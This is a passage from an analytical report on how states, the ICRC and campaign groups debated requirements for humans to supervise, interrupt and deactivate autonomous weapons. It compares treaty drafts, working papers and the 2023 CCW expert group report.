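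Much of this vagueness was deliberate. Boulanin and colleagues had argued that specifying the criteria for human control in technical detail would be difficult and perhaps counterproductive, because the right combination depends on the weapon, the place and the people using it. Davison similarly thought it hard to set limits on duration and area for all circumstances. Maurer acknowledged that all the recommendations needed further elaboration, and that states would have to determine the content of any new rules.

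A general principle is easier to apply to weapons that do not exist yet than a numerical limit is. But a government can accept the principle and then interpret "effective" and "timely" to fit the weapons it already has. Numerical limits would be easier to check, though any single figure would be too strict for some weapons and too lenient for others.

### When circumstances change after launch

The ICRC's legal argument for the requirement is that circumstances may change between activation and strike, so that the user's earlier judgement no longer holds. In the ICRC's example, an enemy force is using a civilian vehicle when the weapon is launched but has stopped by the time the weapon finds the vehicle. Even if a target is still military, civilians may have moved close to it, making the expected harm to them excessive.

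International humanitarian law already covers a change of this kind. Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack once it is apparent that they are aiming at something other than a military objective, or that civilians would suffer excessive harm. Davison linked supervision and deactivation to the rules on precautions in attack, which include this article. Users generally need to supervise the weapon to notice that an attack should stop, and they need a way to stop the weapon to comply. The ICRC warned in 2021 that users would become less able to recognise that an attack should stop and less able to intervene in time.

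The recommendation's other restrictions are partly meant to keep the supervisor's task manageable. Suppose one weapon searches 1 square kilometre for 10 minutes and another searches 100 square kilometres for 6 hours. The second covers 100 times the area for 36 times as long, so if civilian vehicles are equally likely to appear anywhere and at any time, its supervisor can expect 3,600 times as many of them. The supervisor also has to stay alert for six hours to notice them. A better display or off switch is unlikely to make up for these difficulties.

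Limits on targets help by reducing what the supervisor has to check. If a weapon attacks only military radars, its supervisor mainly has to watch for people and civilian objects nearby. If it attacks trucks that soldiers have borrowed, the supervisor also has to find out who is using each truck at that moment. Limits on targets, area and time also reduce the danger when supervision fails. If an enemy jams the link, a weapon that can hit only radars in an empty area for another five minutes is much less dangerous than one that can hit vehicles in a town until its fuel runs out.

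### Why an off switch is not enough

The recommendation calls for a combination of measures, so a trained operator and a working stop control are not enough to satisfy it. A loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target, could have both while searching a city for trucks and still fall short of the other limits. Trucks are not military objectives by nature, a city is full of civilians, and a long search over a wide area makes it more likely that circumstances will change. The ICRC gave its limits on targets and situations as examples, introduced by "such as", so states could draw them somewhat differently, but they would still need to combine limits on use with human supervision.

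The ICRC recommended banning two groups of autonomous weapons, with no exception for weapons that a person can stop. It proposed the four restrictions, including the requirement for human supervision, only for weapons "that would not be prohibited".

A supervisor who cannot predict what an autonomous weapon will do cannot tell when to intervene. In the ICRC's view, users who don't know what could trigger the weapon's strikes are also carrying out an indiscriminate attack from the moment they activate it, because they are firing blind. A later command to stop may reduce the harm, but it does not make the activation lawful.

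The ICRC gave both legal and ethical reasons for banning autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier may surrender or collapse from a wound seconds before a strike, leaving a supervisor very little time to notice and react. The ICRC also holds that a decision to kill requires real human deliberation, which a sensor match cannot replace. Boulanin and colleagues had asked in 2020 whether a human veto over the machine's choice might be enough deliberation. The ban implies that it is not, at least when the targets are people.

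The ban would not cover a gun that fires at people only after an operator has chosen the target, because such a gun is not autonomous. A border sentry gun could be lawful under the proposal in a mode that waits for the operator's decision, but banned in a mode that fires unless the operator objects. If the operator approves the machine's choices without scrutiny, Boulanin and colleagues regard the gun as an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one.

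Supporters of autonomous weapons object that machines may eventually follow the law better than frightened or exhausted soldiers, so a ban could lead to more deaths. The ICRC replies that people decide to use force in either case, so the relevant comparison is between people who choose the specific targets of their weapons and people who do not. It argues that not knowing the target can only make lawful decisions harder.

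The reply corrects the comparison but does not fully answer the objection. A soldier who chooses a specific target may still identify it wrongly, and whether soldiers make this mistake more or less often than autonomous weapons is a question of fact. The ICRC bases its conclusion on how the weapons work, not on measured error rates. The ethical argument does not depend on those rates, because the ICRC would object to a machine process deciding who dies even if it rarely made mistakes.

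### A ship's missile defence under the four limits

The ICRC's president cited the defence of warships against incoming missiles as one way armed forces already use autonomous weapons in limited circumstances. A Phalanx-type gun on a ship far out at sea falls under neither ban. It targets missiles, not people, and the crew can know in advance what will make it fire because its checks on speed and direction are fixed.

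An incoming missile is a military objective by nature and will remain one for the few seconds before the gun hits it, so the gun meets the *limit on targets*. But a fast aircraft on the wrong course could fit the same target profile, so the crew must rely on the other limits to keep such aircraft away.

The captain can help meet the *limit on duration, area and scale* by switching the automatic mode on when an attack is likely and off afterwards. The gun's short range and small magazine also restrict where it can strike and how often.

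The *limit on situations of use* protects civilians most here. The ICRC cites the high seas, far from shipping lanes and fishing areas, as a place where armed forces can manage the risks more easily. The navy can also declare an exclusion zone, warn approaching ships and aircraft by radio, and watch on radar for any that ignore the warning.

The *requirement for supervision, intervention and deactivation* is the hardest to meet. An operator with six seconds before impact can hardly assess one missile, let alone several arriving together. For a ship under attack by many missiles, Boulanin and colleagues propose compensating for the limits of human supervision with stricter controls on the weapon and its surroundings.

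The operator may still have time to protect civilians. An airliner flying at 250 metres per second needs more than three minutes to cover 50 kilometres. An operator watching the wider area can notice the airliner, warn its pilots and take the gun out of automatic mode before it comes within range. This supervision is timely enough to protect the airliner, though not to assess each missile. If "timely" meant that a person must be able to assess every shot, few last-line missile defences could comply, and the ICRC would have ruled out the practice it used as a model.

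The result changes if the ship sails into a strait with ferries and passenger flights. The gun, operator and switch are the same, but the navy can no longer keep civilians out, and an aircraft may come within range before anyone has identified it. If the captain requires an operator to approve each burst of fire, the four limits no longer apply, but the approval may come too late to stop a missile.

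## How supporters of a treaty used the requirement, 2021 to 2024

Governments and campaign groups that wanted a treaty readily took up the ICRC's idea of combining bans with restrictions, but they were less consistent about its last restriction, that humans be able to supervise, interrupt and deactivate the weapons. Two proposals to the CCW's expert group required that a person be able to stop an autonomous weapon. Declarations from Latin America and the Caribbean instead called for "meaningful human control" and left future negotiators to define it.

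### A draft protocol and an Austrian paper

Argentina and ten other states gave the expert group a complete text for a new protocol to the CCW, *Draft Protocol VI* (2022). Under its definition of meaningful human control, operators must be able to "effectively supervise any weapon", to interact with it in ways that are "directive or preventive", and to "deactivate, terminate, or abort" its operation. These abilities closely match the supervision, intervention and deactivation that the ICRC recommended, but the draft doesn't mention the ICRC.

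Putting supervision, interruption and deactivation in a definition changes their legal effect. The ICRC proposed supervision as a condition for weapons that states would continue to allow. In the draft protocol, a lack of supervision is part of the test for a ban, because the sponsors wanted to prohibit weapons designed to attack outside meaningful human control. The wording weakens the ban considerably, because the article joins two conditions with "and". Read literally, it bans a weapon only if the weapon escapes human control and its use also violates humanitarian law or the dictates of public conscience. A government could argue that a weapon nobody can stop is still permissible if its use violates neither.

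Another clause requires states to keep weapons under control throughout their life cycle, including by "remote or controlled deactivation to reduce or limit unplanned damage". Because the aim is to limit damage and the draft sets no time requirement, a command that arrives only after the first wrongful strike would satisfy this clause. It would not be "timely", as the ICRC recommends, if intervention is meant to prevent such strikes.

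The sponsors submitted a revised draft in May 2023 (CCW/GGE.1/2023/WP.6). UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, lists fourteen sponsors, among them Colombia, Peru and Palestine, which had not sponsored the first version. Fourteen supporters later summarised the revision for the Secretary-General, who reprinted their summary in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a United Nations report collecting the views of governments and other organisations. The summary separates regulations from prohibitions and describes the regulations as ensuring "effective human oversight, intervention and deactivation". The ICRC had used nearly the same phrase, also for regulations, but had included the word "timely".

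The ICRC likely had some influence on the sponsors, since its wording had been public for two years when they made their changes and its delegates spoke in the same meetings. The resemblance does not prove that the sponsors copied it, however. They attributed their changes to the expert group's discussions and to a proposal by a group of states led by the United States, from which they took elements for the new section on regulations. The documented citation is by the ICRC, whose 2024 submission cites both the draft protocol and a paper by Austria.

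Austria's *Revised working paper* (2023), submitted that March as WP.1, concentrates on the person who authorises the weapon's use. That person must understand what will trigger a strike, including an unintended one, and assess the surroundings in which the weapon will operate. They must also limit how long and where it operates, and how many engagements it carries out, tightly enough to make an informed judgement about the outcome. They must be "in a position to readjust, interrupt or deactivate a system" if it would otherwise go on operating outside the context of that judgement.

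Austria specified when a person must be able to step in, which the ICRC had not done. Suppose a commander authorises a search for armoured vehicles in a valley after checking that no civilians are there, and a column of refugees then turns onto the valley road. The weapon is working properly and is still within its permitted area and time, but the commander's judgement no longer holds because it assumed there were no civilians in the valley. Austria's wording refers to what continued operation "would" do, so the commander should be able to act before the refugees come within reach of the weapon. Somebody therefore has to watch the road, although Austria does not explicitly ask for supervision.

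Austria also proposed a heavier consequence for failing the requirement, a ban on weapons that cannot meet all its conditions. A weapon that its user cannot interrupt or readjust would therefore be unacceptable, however well the user understood it. The ICRC proposed an unqualified ban on weapons that target people. Austria's paper would ban only those that do so "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person", and a state might claim that its own weapon does not.

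### The regional declarations

Latin American and Caribbean states met in Belén, Costa Rica, on 23 and 24 February 2023. The ICRC's president warned them that unconstrained use of autonomous weapons risks a loss of control over the use of force (Spoljaric Egger, 2023, *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference*). The resulting Belén Communiqué calls for urgent negotiations on a treaty with prohibitions and regulations "to guarantee meaningful human control", but contains nothing on supervision, intervention or deactivation. It mentions the ICRC only as one of several bodies that had expressed concern and called for a treaty. A month later, the leaders of 22 countries in Latin America and on the Iberian peninsula issued a similar communiqué, which also did not require that people be able to stop the weapon.

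The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted its own declaration in Port of Spain on 6 September 2023. *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference*, an announcement by Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition that campaigns for a treaty, quotes the declaration's central commitment. The states would work towards banning unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons that can use force without meaningful human control, and weapons "designed or employed to apply force against persons". They would regulate other autonomous weapons. The outline is very close to the ICRC's, and the ban on targeting people is phrased in nearly the same way, but the commitment does not specify what the regulations should require.

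Caribbean governments had more detailed wording readily available. In a 2023 appeal to them, the ICRC's director for the Americas repeated the whole list of restrictions, including "effective human supervision, timely intervention and deactivation".

| Text | Words on supervising or stopping the weapon | Connection with the ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC recommendation, May 2021 | "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation" | Original wording |
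| Draft Protocol VI, August 2022 | "effectively supervise"; "deactivate, terminate, or abort" | Similar content, no credit |
| Belén Communiqué, February 2023 | None | Names the ICRC among those calling for a treaty |
| Austria's paper, March 2023 | "readjust, interrupt or deactivate" | Similar content, no credit |
| Revised draft protocol, May 2023, as supporters summarised it | "effective human oversight, intervention and deactivation" | Nearly the same wording, no credit |
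| CARICOM Declaration, September 2023 (central commitment) | None | Very similar bans, no credit |

A regional declaration commits governments to negotiate and rarely contains operational rules, so the gaps in the table are not evidence of opposition. The Belén Communiqué refers to the draft protocol, and several of the countries at the conference had sponsored the protocol. Sierra Leone, another sponsor, hosted a regional conference in Freetown in 2024, which *Advocating for a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems* lists as one of a series. Whatever the outcome in Freetown, the evidence that Sierra Leone supported a power to deactivate is its sponsorship of the draft protocol. A government that signed only a declaration had promised to seek human control, but could still decide that this did not include a stop control.

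### "Meaningful human control"

Campaigners had built their case around the phrase "meaningful human control" years before the ICRC's recommendation. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a 2016 paper from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argued that people should control individual attacks. The phrase is politically useful because a government can support it without first settling which weapons it would have to give up, but even its supporters disagree about what makes control meaningful.

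Human Rights Watch built its proposed treaty elements around a general obligation for states to retain meaningful human control over the use of force and prohibit weapons that lack it. This obligation can include the power to intervene after activation, but only as one means of control among others. Bonnie Docherty, a senior researcher at the organisation, took a similar approach at the Belén conference. In *Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*, Docherty (2023) dealt mainly with which weapons to prohibit, concentrating on those that target people and those that apply force without meaningful human control.

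Stop Killer Robots (2023), in a set of questions and answers, put more weight on how armed forces restrict a weapon's use. It wrote that some weapons with autonomous functions have existed for decades and that people have generally kept meaningful control of them. It attributed this to limits on the types of target, the duration of operation, and the area and environment in which the weapons work. The ICRC had also noted those limits in 2021, but had stressed real-time supervision by an operator as well. Both descriptions fit a ship's close-in gun, but they lead to different priorities for a treaty, because someone who credits the limits will want the treaty to set those first.

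Article 36's response to the ICRC in May 2021 was about process, so it understandably did not discuss supervision, intervention or deactivation. It summed up everything outside the two bans as "other regulations on the design and use of systems". It wrote that unstable terms and incompatible starting points had held back the discussion for years, and that an agreed structure could help governments discover that they had more in common than they realised. It wanted the CCW's next review conference to move directly to negotiations, or states to begin them independently. In *Constructive conversations in the CCW provide a foundation for productive work elsewhere*, written after the meeting at which Austria presented its paper, Moyes and Sohrabi (2023) still expected the discussions to be useful mainly outside the CCW.

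A later briefing by Article 36 (2025) lists informed moral and legal assessment, predictability and limits on use among the core elements of human control. Stop Killer Robots' *Convergences in state positions on human control* found much common ground among states, even though they variously described the control they wanted as "meaningful", "sufficient" or "appropriate". Campaigners had a reason to look for agreement, so this is better evidence that a compromise was possible than that governments would accept any particular rule.

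### Why some supporters put limits before the stop control

One reason for preferring limits is that the user of an autonomous weapon makes the decisive choices before activating it. A stop control cannot make up for a failure to understand the weapon at that point. The chair's summary of an April 2024 conference in Vienna, which Austria hosted and 144 states attended, makes this point. It concludes that weapons nobody can adequately understand or confine to a specific context "cannot be subject to human control".

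The Vienna summary warns that weapons valued for their speed may leave no room for meaningful human control. This is another reason for limits on area and targets, which still work when events move too fast for an operator to intervene.

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024) warned the expert group that automation bias can make human control merely nominal. Several governments likewise told the United Nations that nominal human input is not enough. If a treaty relied mainly on a stop control, states could comply by fitting one to weapons they would otherwise have had to restrict.

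A hypothetical calculation shows how much the limits can achieve. A weapon searches an area that a civilian convoy enters once every five hours on average, and it will attack any convoy unless someone stops it. If there is a supervisor, that person stops the attack four times out of five.

| Mission | Convoys expected per mission | Convoys attacked per mission |
|---|---|---|
| Six hours, no supervisor | 1.2 | 1.2 |
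| Six hours, with supervisor | 1.2 | 0.24, about one in every 4 missions |
| Ten minutes, no supervisor | 0.033 | 0.033, one in every 30 missions |
| Ten minutes, with supervisor | 0.033 | 0.0067, one in every 150 missions |

In this example, a short mission without a supervisor is about seven times safer than a long one with a fairly good supervisor, but this comparison overstates the benefit of the time limit. An army that wants six hours of searching could fly 36 ten-minute missions in a row, and without supervision these would meet as many convoys as a single long mission. The limit protects civilians only if someone checks the area again before each launch and holds the weapon back when a convoy is near. Campaigners want short missions so that a person makes a fresh judgement before the next one. A treaty that limited the duration of each mission but did not require a new assessment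 would miss most of the benefit.

Some governments that favoured new rules also doubted that a person must always be able to communicate with the weapon. Finland, which was open to either a political or a legally binding agreement, told the United Nations that meaningful human involvement "does not always require constant human-machine connection", provided the user had ensured compliance with humanitarian law in some other way. It also said that the weapon must have a specific mission limited in time and space. Finland's argument is much stronger for a weapon that will operate for seconds against a military radar in an empty area than for one that may search for hours, because a longer search requires the user to predict everything that could happen in the meantime.

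### Why a stop control is still needed

Limits set before activation depend on a forecast of conditions during the mission. In the valley example, the commander chose a short mission in an empty place, but the refugees arrived anyway. The weapon will keep operating because it is still inside its permitted area and has time left, and an automatic shut-off at the end of the mission comes too late. Only someone who knows about the refugees and can stop the weapon can protect them.

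Forecasts may also fail because the weapon malfunctions. Software normally enforces the limits on area and duration, so a fault that sends a weapon out of its area may also disable the mechanism that should keep it there. The draft protocol's clause on "unplanned damage" fits this situation. An independent means of deactivation gives the user another chance to stop the weapon, though it will not help if the same fault has cut the radio link.

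A further argument is that the legal duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack continues after launch. Supporters of pre-set limits can answer that this duty does not require every weapon to be recallable, since nobody can call back an artillery shell. But a shell lands within minutes and does not search for a target, whereas an autonomous weapon may still be choosing targets hours later. The comparison becomes less convincing the longer the weapon searches.

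Austria's paper is the better answer to this dispute because it connects the two safeguards. The user limits the weapon's operation to make an informed judgement, and keeps the ability to interrupt it in case the facts behind that judgement change. This is also the most sensible reading of the ICRC's call for a combination of restrictions.

Whether a very short, tightly limited mission can do without a stop control remains an open question. Boulanin and colleagues had allowed for a few such cases in 2020, and Finland's position suggests a similar exception. Austria's wording makes no exception. Negotiators could allow one, but they would need to specify how short the mission must be and how empty the area. Otherwise, states would apply the exception to weapons for which a stop control is merely inconvenient.

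### The joint call and the Secretary-General's report

On 5 October 2023, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president jointly urged states to conclude a treaty with clear prohibitions and restrictions by 2026. Their appeal did not oblige any state to accept such a treaty.

Governments that welcomed the call mostly repeated its demand for a treaty. Austria told the United Nations in May 2024 that it strongly supported the call, and defended 2026 as an appropriate date. In the same submission, it said meaningful human control includes understanding the weapon, assessing the context, and limiting duration, area, engagements and targets. This description omits the power to "readjust, interrupt or deactivate", though Austria referred readers to its working papers for details. Fiji quoted the call and asked for rules ensuring that users effectively control and understand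 the weapons and limit the area and duration of their use, but it did not mention deactivation.

The Secretary-General collected these views in his July 2024 report. His summary of what states consider necessary for human control has six elements, and the last is "the ability to interrupt or deactivate the system". States had also suggested that operators continuously monitor the weapon and be able to terminate its operation, which he classed as a way of reducing risk. They had proposed self-destruction and self-deactivation as technical safeguards. One proposal, that a person approve every decision to use force, goes well beyond the ICRC's requirement.

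The summary reports which ideas states raised, but not how many states raised them. The individual submissions suggest that few did. The report contains 43, in roughly alphabetical order. Of the eighteen from Argentina to Ireland, only two name a person's ability to interrupt or deactivate the weapon:

- *Costa Rica* wanted users to be able to adjust targets to the environment, restrict the system's autonomy and "deactivate the system when necessary".
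- *Ireland* wanted people to retain "the ability to intervene, interrupt and deactivate" weapons throughout their life cycles. It also listed the inability to interrupt or deactivate an autonomous mode among the features that cause acute concern.

Fourteen states, including Costa Rica, also supported the requirement in the joint submission on the draft protocol. Other governments in the group of eighteen asked for something weaker or different. Egypt wanted autonomous weapons to remain under meaningful human control and supervision. France, which supported a new CCW protocol, wanted people to monitor the reliability of deployed weapons and approve any substantial change to the mission. Germany asked for continuous human control as well as built-in self-destruction and self-deactivation, but did not specify that an operator must be able to switch the weapon off.

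Germany's definitions would have narrowed the requirement further. It argued that the Patriot missile system is automatic, not autonomous, because its software detects and engages targets by fixed rules, while an autonomous system works with probabilities. Germany therefore thought Patriot should be able to operate without human intervention after activation. The ICRC counts such systems as autonomous weapons, so they would need supervision and a means of deactivation under its proposal.

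The eighteen submissions are not a representative sample. They were selected alphabetically and include China's and India's, neither of which mentions a way to stop the weapon, but none from Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Australia's entry is little more than the headings of a longer document. Governments that did not mention deactivation may also have assumed that human control includes it, and most of the submissions endorsed human control in some form.

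None of these submissions credits the ICRC for the requirement, even where the wording is close. Ireland adopted the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon and cited the organisation on ethics, but it cited a European Union statement for the ability to intervene, interrupt and deactivate. Guterres did not mention the requirement in his own conclusions. He renewed his call for a treaty by 2026 that would ban autonomous weapons that operate "without human control or oversight" and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate all others.

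## Proposals based on existing law, 2022 to 2023

While Argentina, Austria and others drafted new rules, several military powers told the same expert group that existing humanitarian law was sufficient, or at least the right place to start. The United States and five allies listed good practices and then restated the law in draft articles. France, Germany and five other European states proposed commitments for governments to implement nationally. Russia saw no need for new rules. None adopted the ICRC's full requirement on supervision, intervention and deactivation, but the European states and Russia included deactivation.

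Other governments had asked for much more. In *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a comparison of the texts written for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Anand and Puscas (2023) report that Chile and Mexico called in 2021 for "constant human supervision" and for an operator able to interrupt and deactivate the weapon. In April 2022, a group of 23 states, including Austria, Ireland and Switzerland, asked for human control that allows "timely intervention and deactivation", the ICRC's phrase.

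### Good practices and draft articles

In *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States restate existing law as duties and add practices that states "intend to" implement "as appropriate". Twelve of these practices concern how people and machines interact. They include realistic testing, operator training, rules of engagement, and "readily understandable human-machine interfaces and controls". None calls for anyone to watch the weapon while it operates or be able to stop it. The six states did not specify what the controls should do, so these could include a stop button.

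The six states did mention three mechanisms, built into the weapon, that work without a human command. A *self-destruct* mechanism destroys the weapon, *self-neutralization* makes it inoperable, and *self-deactivation* means that it stops working once a component such as its battery is irreversibly exhausted. The states gave these as examples of the limits on targets, duration, area and scale that measures against unintended strikes "can include". The ICRC wanted those limits to be binding rules, whereas the six states offered them as examples of good practice.

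A year later the same governments turned the principles into seven articles. Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom, and the United States' *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) requires developers to build weapons whose effects users can anticipate and control, as far as the rules on distinction and proportionality demand it. A commander can exercise much of this control before launch by choosing where and when to use the weapon. During development, states "should" test the weapon, review its legality and consider precautions such as self-destruct mechanisms, which the 2022 principles had listed as measures a state could take. A state that considered a self-destruct mechanism and decided against it would still comply.

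The article on precautions comes closest to addressing supervision. Commanders need to assess which precautions are feasible, and these "may include" moving the operation to another place or time, giving warnings, and "monitoring the operation of the weapon system". They may also include choosing other munitions or another way of operating the weapon, if this offers "the same or superior military advantage". The article therefore gives a commander little reason to choose a supervised weapon over an unsupervised one if the supervised weapon is slower or easier to jam. The articles do not mention cancelling or suspending an attack, but they leave the existing duty to do so intact, because the last article states that they neither create a legal obligation nor authorise departures from one.

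The most useful article requires a combatant's reliance on a weapon's autonomous functions to be in good faith and consistent with due diligence. Whether that reliance is lawful may depend on how well the function is expected to perform, what alternatives customary military practice offers, and how urgent the situation is. A ship's crew with six seconds to stop a missile can rely on the machine far more readily than a commander who has hours to look for trucks. Unlike a uniform rule on supervision, this standard adjusts to the weapon and the situation.

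A munition with no radio receiver might search a few square kilometres for armoured vehicles and destroy itself after 20 minutes. Under the draft articles, an army could use it after adequate tests and a legal review if the commander expected few or no civilians in the area and judged the likely harm acceptable. The ICRC's requirement, read strictly, would rule it out because nobody could deactivate it after launch.

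American policy was more explicit than either paper. The Defense Department's AI ethical principles, which the United States cited to the United Nations in 2024, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways.

Support for the draft articles grew slowly. UNODA lists Poland as a sponsor of a later 2023 revision. *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024), a collection by the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will, shows that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had joined by 2024.

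The United Kingdom also proposed a manual on how the law applies to autonomous weapons, modelled on earlier non-binding manuals on cyber and naval warfare. Anand and Puscas describe its outline as stricter on human judgement than on human intervention. Under the outline, attackers cannot delegate the duty to take precautions to a weapon, and the principle of distinction requires the ability to observe, recognise and exercise judgement about a situation. The outline did not settle whether a person must keep exercising that judgement after launch.

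### The two-tier papers of France, Germany and their partners

France and Germany agreed that existing law should be the basis, but they wanted states to make further commitments. In a 2021 outline they proposed ruling out weapons that operate entirely outside a human chain of command and regulating the rest, an approach diplomats call two-tier. Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden developed it in their *Working paper* (2022).

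The first tier covers only "fully autonomous" lethal weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". Few armed forces would want such a weapon, and a commander who chooses the mission and the area can claim to have kept some control. The ICRC's proposed bans, on unpredictable weapons and on those that target people, would cover many more weapons.

In the second tier, states would commit to develop and use other autonomous weapons only under certain conditions. People must be able to foresee how the weapon will act, limit its operation in space and time, and "monitor the reliability and usability of the system". During use, they must approve any substantial change to the mission and have communication links and the "ability to de-activate the system if and when necessary, unless technically not feasible".

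That is a proposed commitment, whereas the six states had offered only examples and good practices. It still differs from the ICRC's recommendation, because monitoring whether a weapon works reliably is a narrower task than watching the road for refugees, and the commitment does not require timely deactivation. The exception for technical infeasibility is a larger problem. The owner of the 20-minute munition could claim the exception because the munition cannot receive a command, even though an engineer could have fitted a receiver. If the exception covers whatever the designer left out, designers have a reason to leave out the communications link.

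The paper's wording on deactivation can also be read more strictly. The paper excuses states from reviewing a weapon's performance after an attack if this is "technically or operationally not feasible", but it omits "operationally" for deactivation. Although the seven states may not have weighed every word, the difference suggests that military inconvenience would not justify a weapon that nobody can switch off.

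In 2022, China proposed banning only autonomous weapons that combine five features, one of which is that nobody can terminate their operation once it has started. It proposed accepting weapons that people can suspend at any time.

### Russia's position

In 2023, Russia submitted a working paper, WP.5, on the Concept that guides its armed forces in developing and using weapons with artificial intelligence. Russia says the Concept dates from 2022. *No New Rules Needed* (2026), an analysis by Gerald Mako for the Lieber Institute at West Point, the American military academy, describes the Concept as internal guidelines on human accountability.

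In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the Russian Federation said that the control system of an autonomous weapon "should provide for intervention by a human operator or the upper-level control system", up to complete deactivation. It named "timely intervention and deactivation" as one of eight means of control. Its list of measures that could reduce risk included continuous monitoring by an operator who can order an emergency end to the mission.

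As worded, this goes further than the six states' articles. But an "upper-level control system" may be another machine, so the sentence does not guarantee that a person can intervene. Russia also insisted that each state choose its own forms of control, and called negotiations on rules of behaviour premature. Its definition of an autonomous weapon covers only "fully autonomous" unmanned systems and excludes ordnance, which could leave out the 20-minute munition. Under this position, as Mako summarises it, commanders keep oversight through mission planning and the authority to abort, without having to follow each engagement.

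### The case against a general duty of supervision

Neither of the six states' two papers argues openly against a duty of supervision, but their treatment of precautions implies a serious legal objection to one. The law requires feasible precautions but does not generally prescribe which ones to take. The papers define feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including military considerations. Watching a weapon until it strikes may be feasible and valuable in some attacks but neither feasible nor valuable in others.

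A weapon that waits for submarines in deep water, for example, operates where civilians hardly ever go, and contact with it is difficult to maintain. A duty of constant supervision would prohibit the weapon or force its user to stay close, with little or no gain in civilian protection.

The objection is stronger against Chile and Mexico, who asked for constant supervision, than against the ICRC, which asked for effective supervision. An operator who checks a quiet stretch of sea at intervals might meet the ICRC's standard. The submarine weapon would still need a way to receive a command, which is a military disadvantage of the ICRC's position.

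The ICRC has a good reason to accept that drawback. Feasibility depends partly on design, and a commander who receives a weapon without a communications link cannot feasibly stop it in any attack. A law that requires only what is feasible during an attack would not cover the decisive choice, which is to build the weapon without a link. The ICRC's May 2021 recommendation would cover that choice because it would regulate the design of these weapons as well as their use.

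Both sides accept that existing law applies and needs some clarification. The ICRC (2025) calls the law's rules technology neutral, and SIPRI (2023) found that the interpretation of some rules remains unclear or contested. The United States told the United Nations that states should set out specifically how the rules apply to autonomous weapons. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the clarification should bind states, and whether it should add a duty to keep a weapon under supervision.

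*Jamming* raises a more practical objection. States want autonomy partly for when communications fail, as the Canberra Working Group, specialists writing for E-International Relations, also observed. A state that obeyed a rule requiring a working communications link could therefore lose to one that did not.

Engineers can reduce the danger of jamming. Mako describes Russian drones in Ukraine that receive commands through a fibre-optic cable, so the operator keeps real-time control despite electronic warfare. The cable also ties the drone to its operator, which makes it unsuitable for a force that wants long range or large numbers. Mako adds that Russian operators have used such drones to attack civilians deliberately. A stop control is therefore no proof of lawful use, though these attacks are not a reason to reject one, since it was never meant to restrain an operator who intends the crime.

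Supporters of *automatic limits* can argue that a timer protects civilians better than a distant operator, who needs a radio link, can be distracted and may trust the machine too much. Russia argued more generally that autonomous weapons can avoid errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state. The draft articles include the related idea that using an autonomous weapon may itself be a feasible precaution if it is more accurate than the alternatives. A munition that hits the right vehicle with a small warhead may endanger fewer people than an artillery barrage directed by a person.

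These arguments justify automatic limits, but a timer cannot replace an operator, because it keeps running when civilians arrive mid-mission, as the refugees did in the valley example. It is most useful as a backup for when the link fails. The six states did not require automatic limits as a substitute, so under their articles a weapon could have neither a timer nor an operator able to stop it.

The last objection is that technical rules become outdated. The six states warned in 2022 that a general threshold of autonomy based on technical criteria would be hard to define, because autonomy is a matter of degree and people's understanding of it changes with the technology. Russia similarly wanted any definition to allow for future weapons. A treaty that prescribed a particular radio link or a ten-second warning might be obsolete before enough states had joined it, and under consensus rules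 a single government could block an amendment.

This is a good argument against specifying numbers, which the ICRC had avoided in 2021 for much the same reason. It is weaker against the ICRC's requirement, which describes what a person must be able to do but doesn't specify the equipment. An operator can supervise effectively through a cable, a satellite or a technology that doesn't exist yet.

There was also a diplomatic reason to begin with existing law. France (2024) argued that only the CCW could produce measures that the states likely to develop autonomous weapons would accept and apply. The ICRC answers that waiting has drawbacks too. In a legal paper, the ICRC (2026) reported a trend towards loosening the constraints on where armed forces use autonomous weapons and against which targets. If practice is already moving away from the old limits, the limits in a text that relies on each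 state's judgement of what is feasible will loosen too.

### What the expert group agreed in May 2023

The group had to reconcile these positions by consensus. Its chair, the Brazilian ambassador Flávio Damico, circulated a draft, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023), which borrowed from several of them. Under the draft, those responsible for using an autonomous weapon "must be in a position, where feasible, to interrupt, disable or otherwise control" it, as necessary to comply with humanitarian law. The draft also called for measures, "where appropriate", to limit targets, duration, area and scale, including through self-destruct and similar mechanisms, and to give trained operators clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions.

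Damico's sentence on interruption imposed a duty with two qualifications and resembled Austria's proposal of that March. It would not have satisfied the ICRC, because it did not require supervision and allowed an exception wherever interruption was not feasible. But Damico did address the power to stop a weapon in a separate sentence, using the word "must".

The group adopted its report on 19 May 2023 without that sentence. The final text, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rapport du Groupe d'experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023, French version), also omits the procedures for deactivation and the automatic mechanisms. It keeps the limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and the training for operators.

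| Text | Supervision during use | Power to interrupt or deactivate | Automatic self-destruction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six states' principles, 2022 | None | None | Example of good practice |
| Seven European states' paper, 2022 | Commitment to monitor reliability | Commitment, unless technically not feasible | None |
| Six states' draft articles, March 2023 | Example of a precaution | None | Example of a feature to consider |
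| Chair's draft, May 2023 | None | Duty, where feasible | Example of a measure, where appropriate |
| Adopted report, May 2023 | None | None | None |
| Russia's submission, 2024 | Example of risk reduction | Recommended, by a person or a higher-level system | None |

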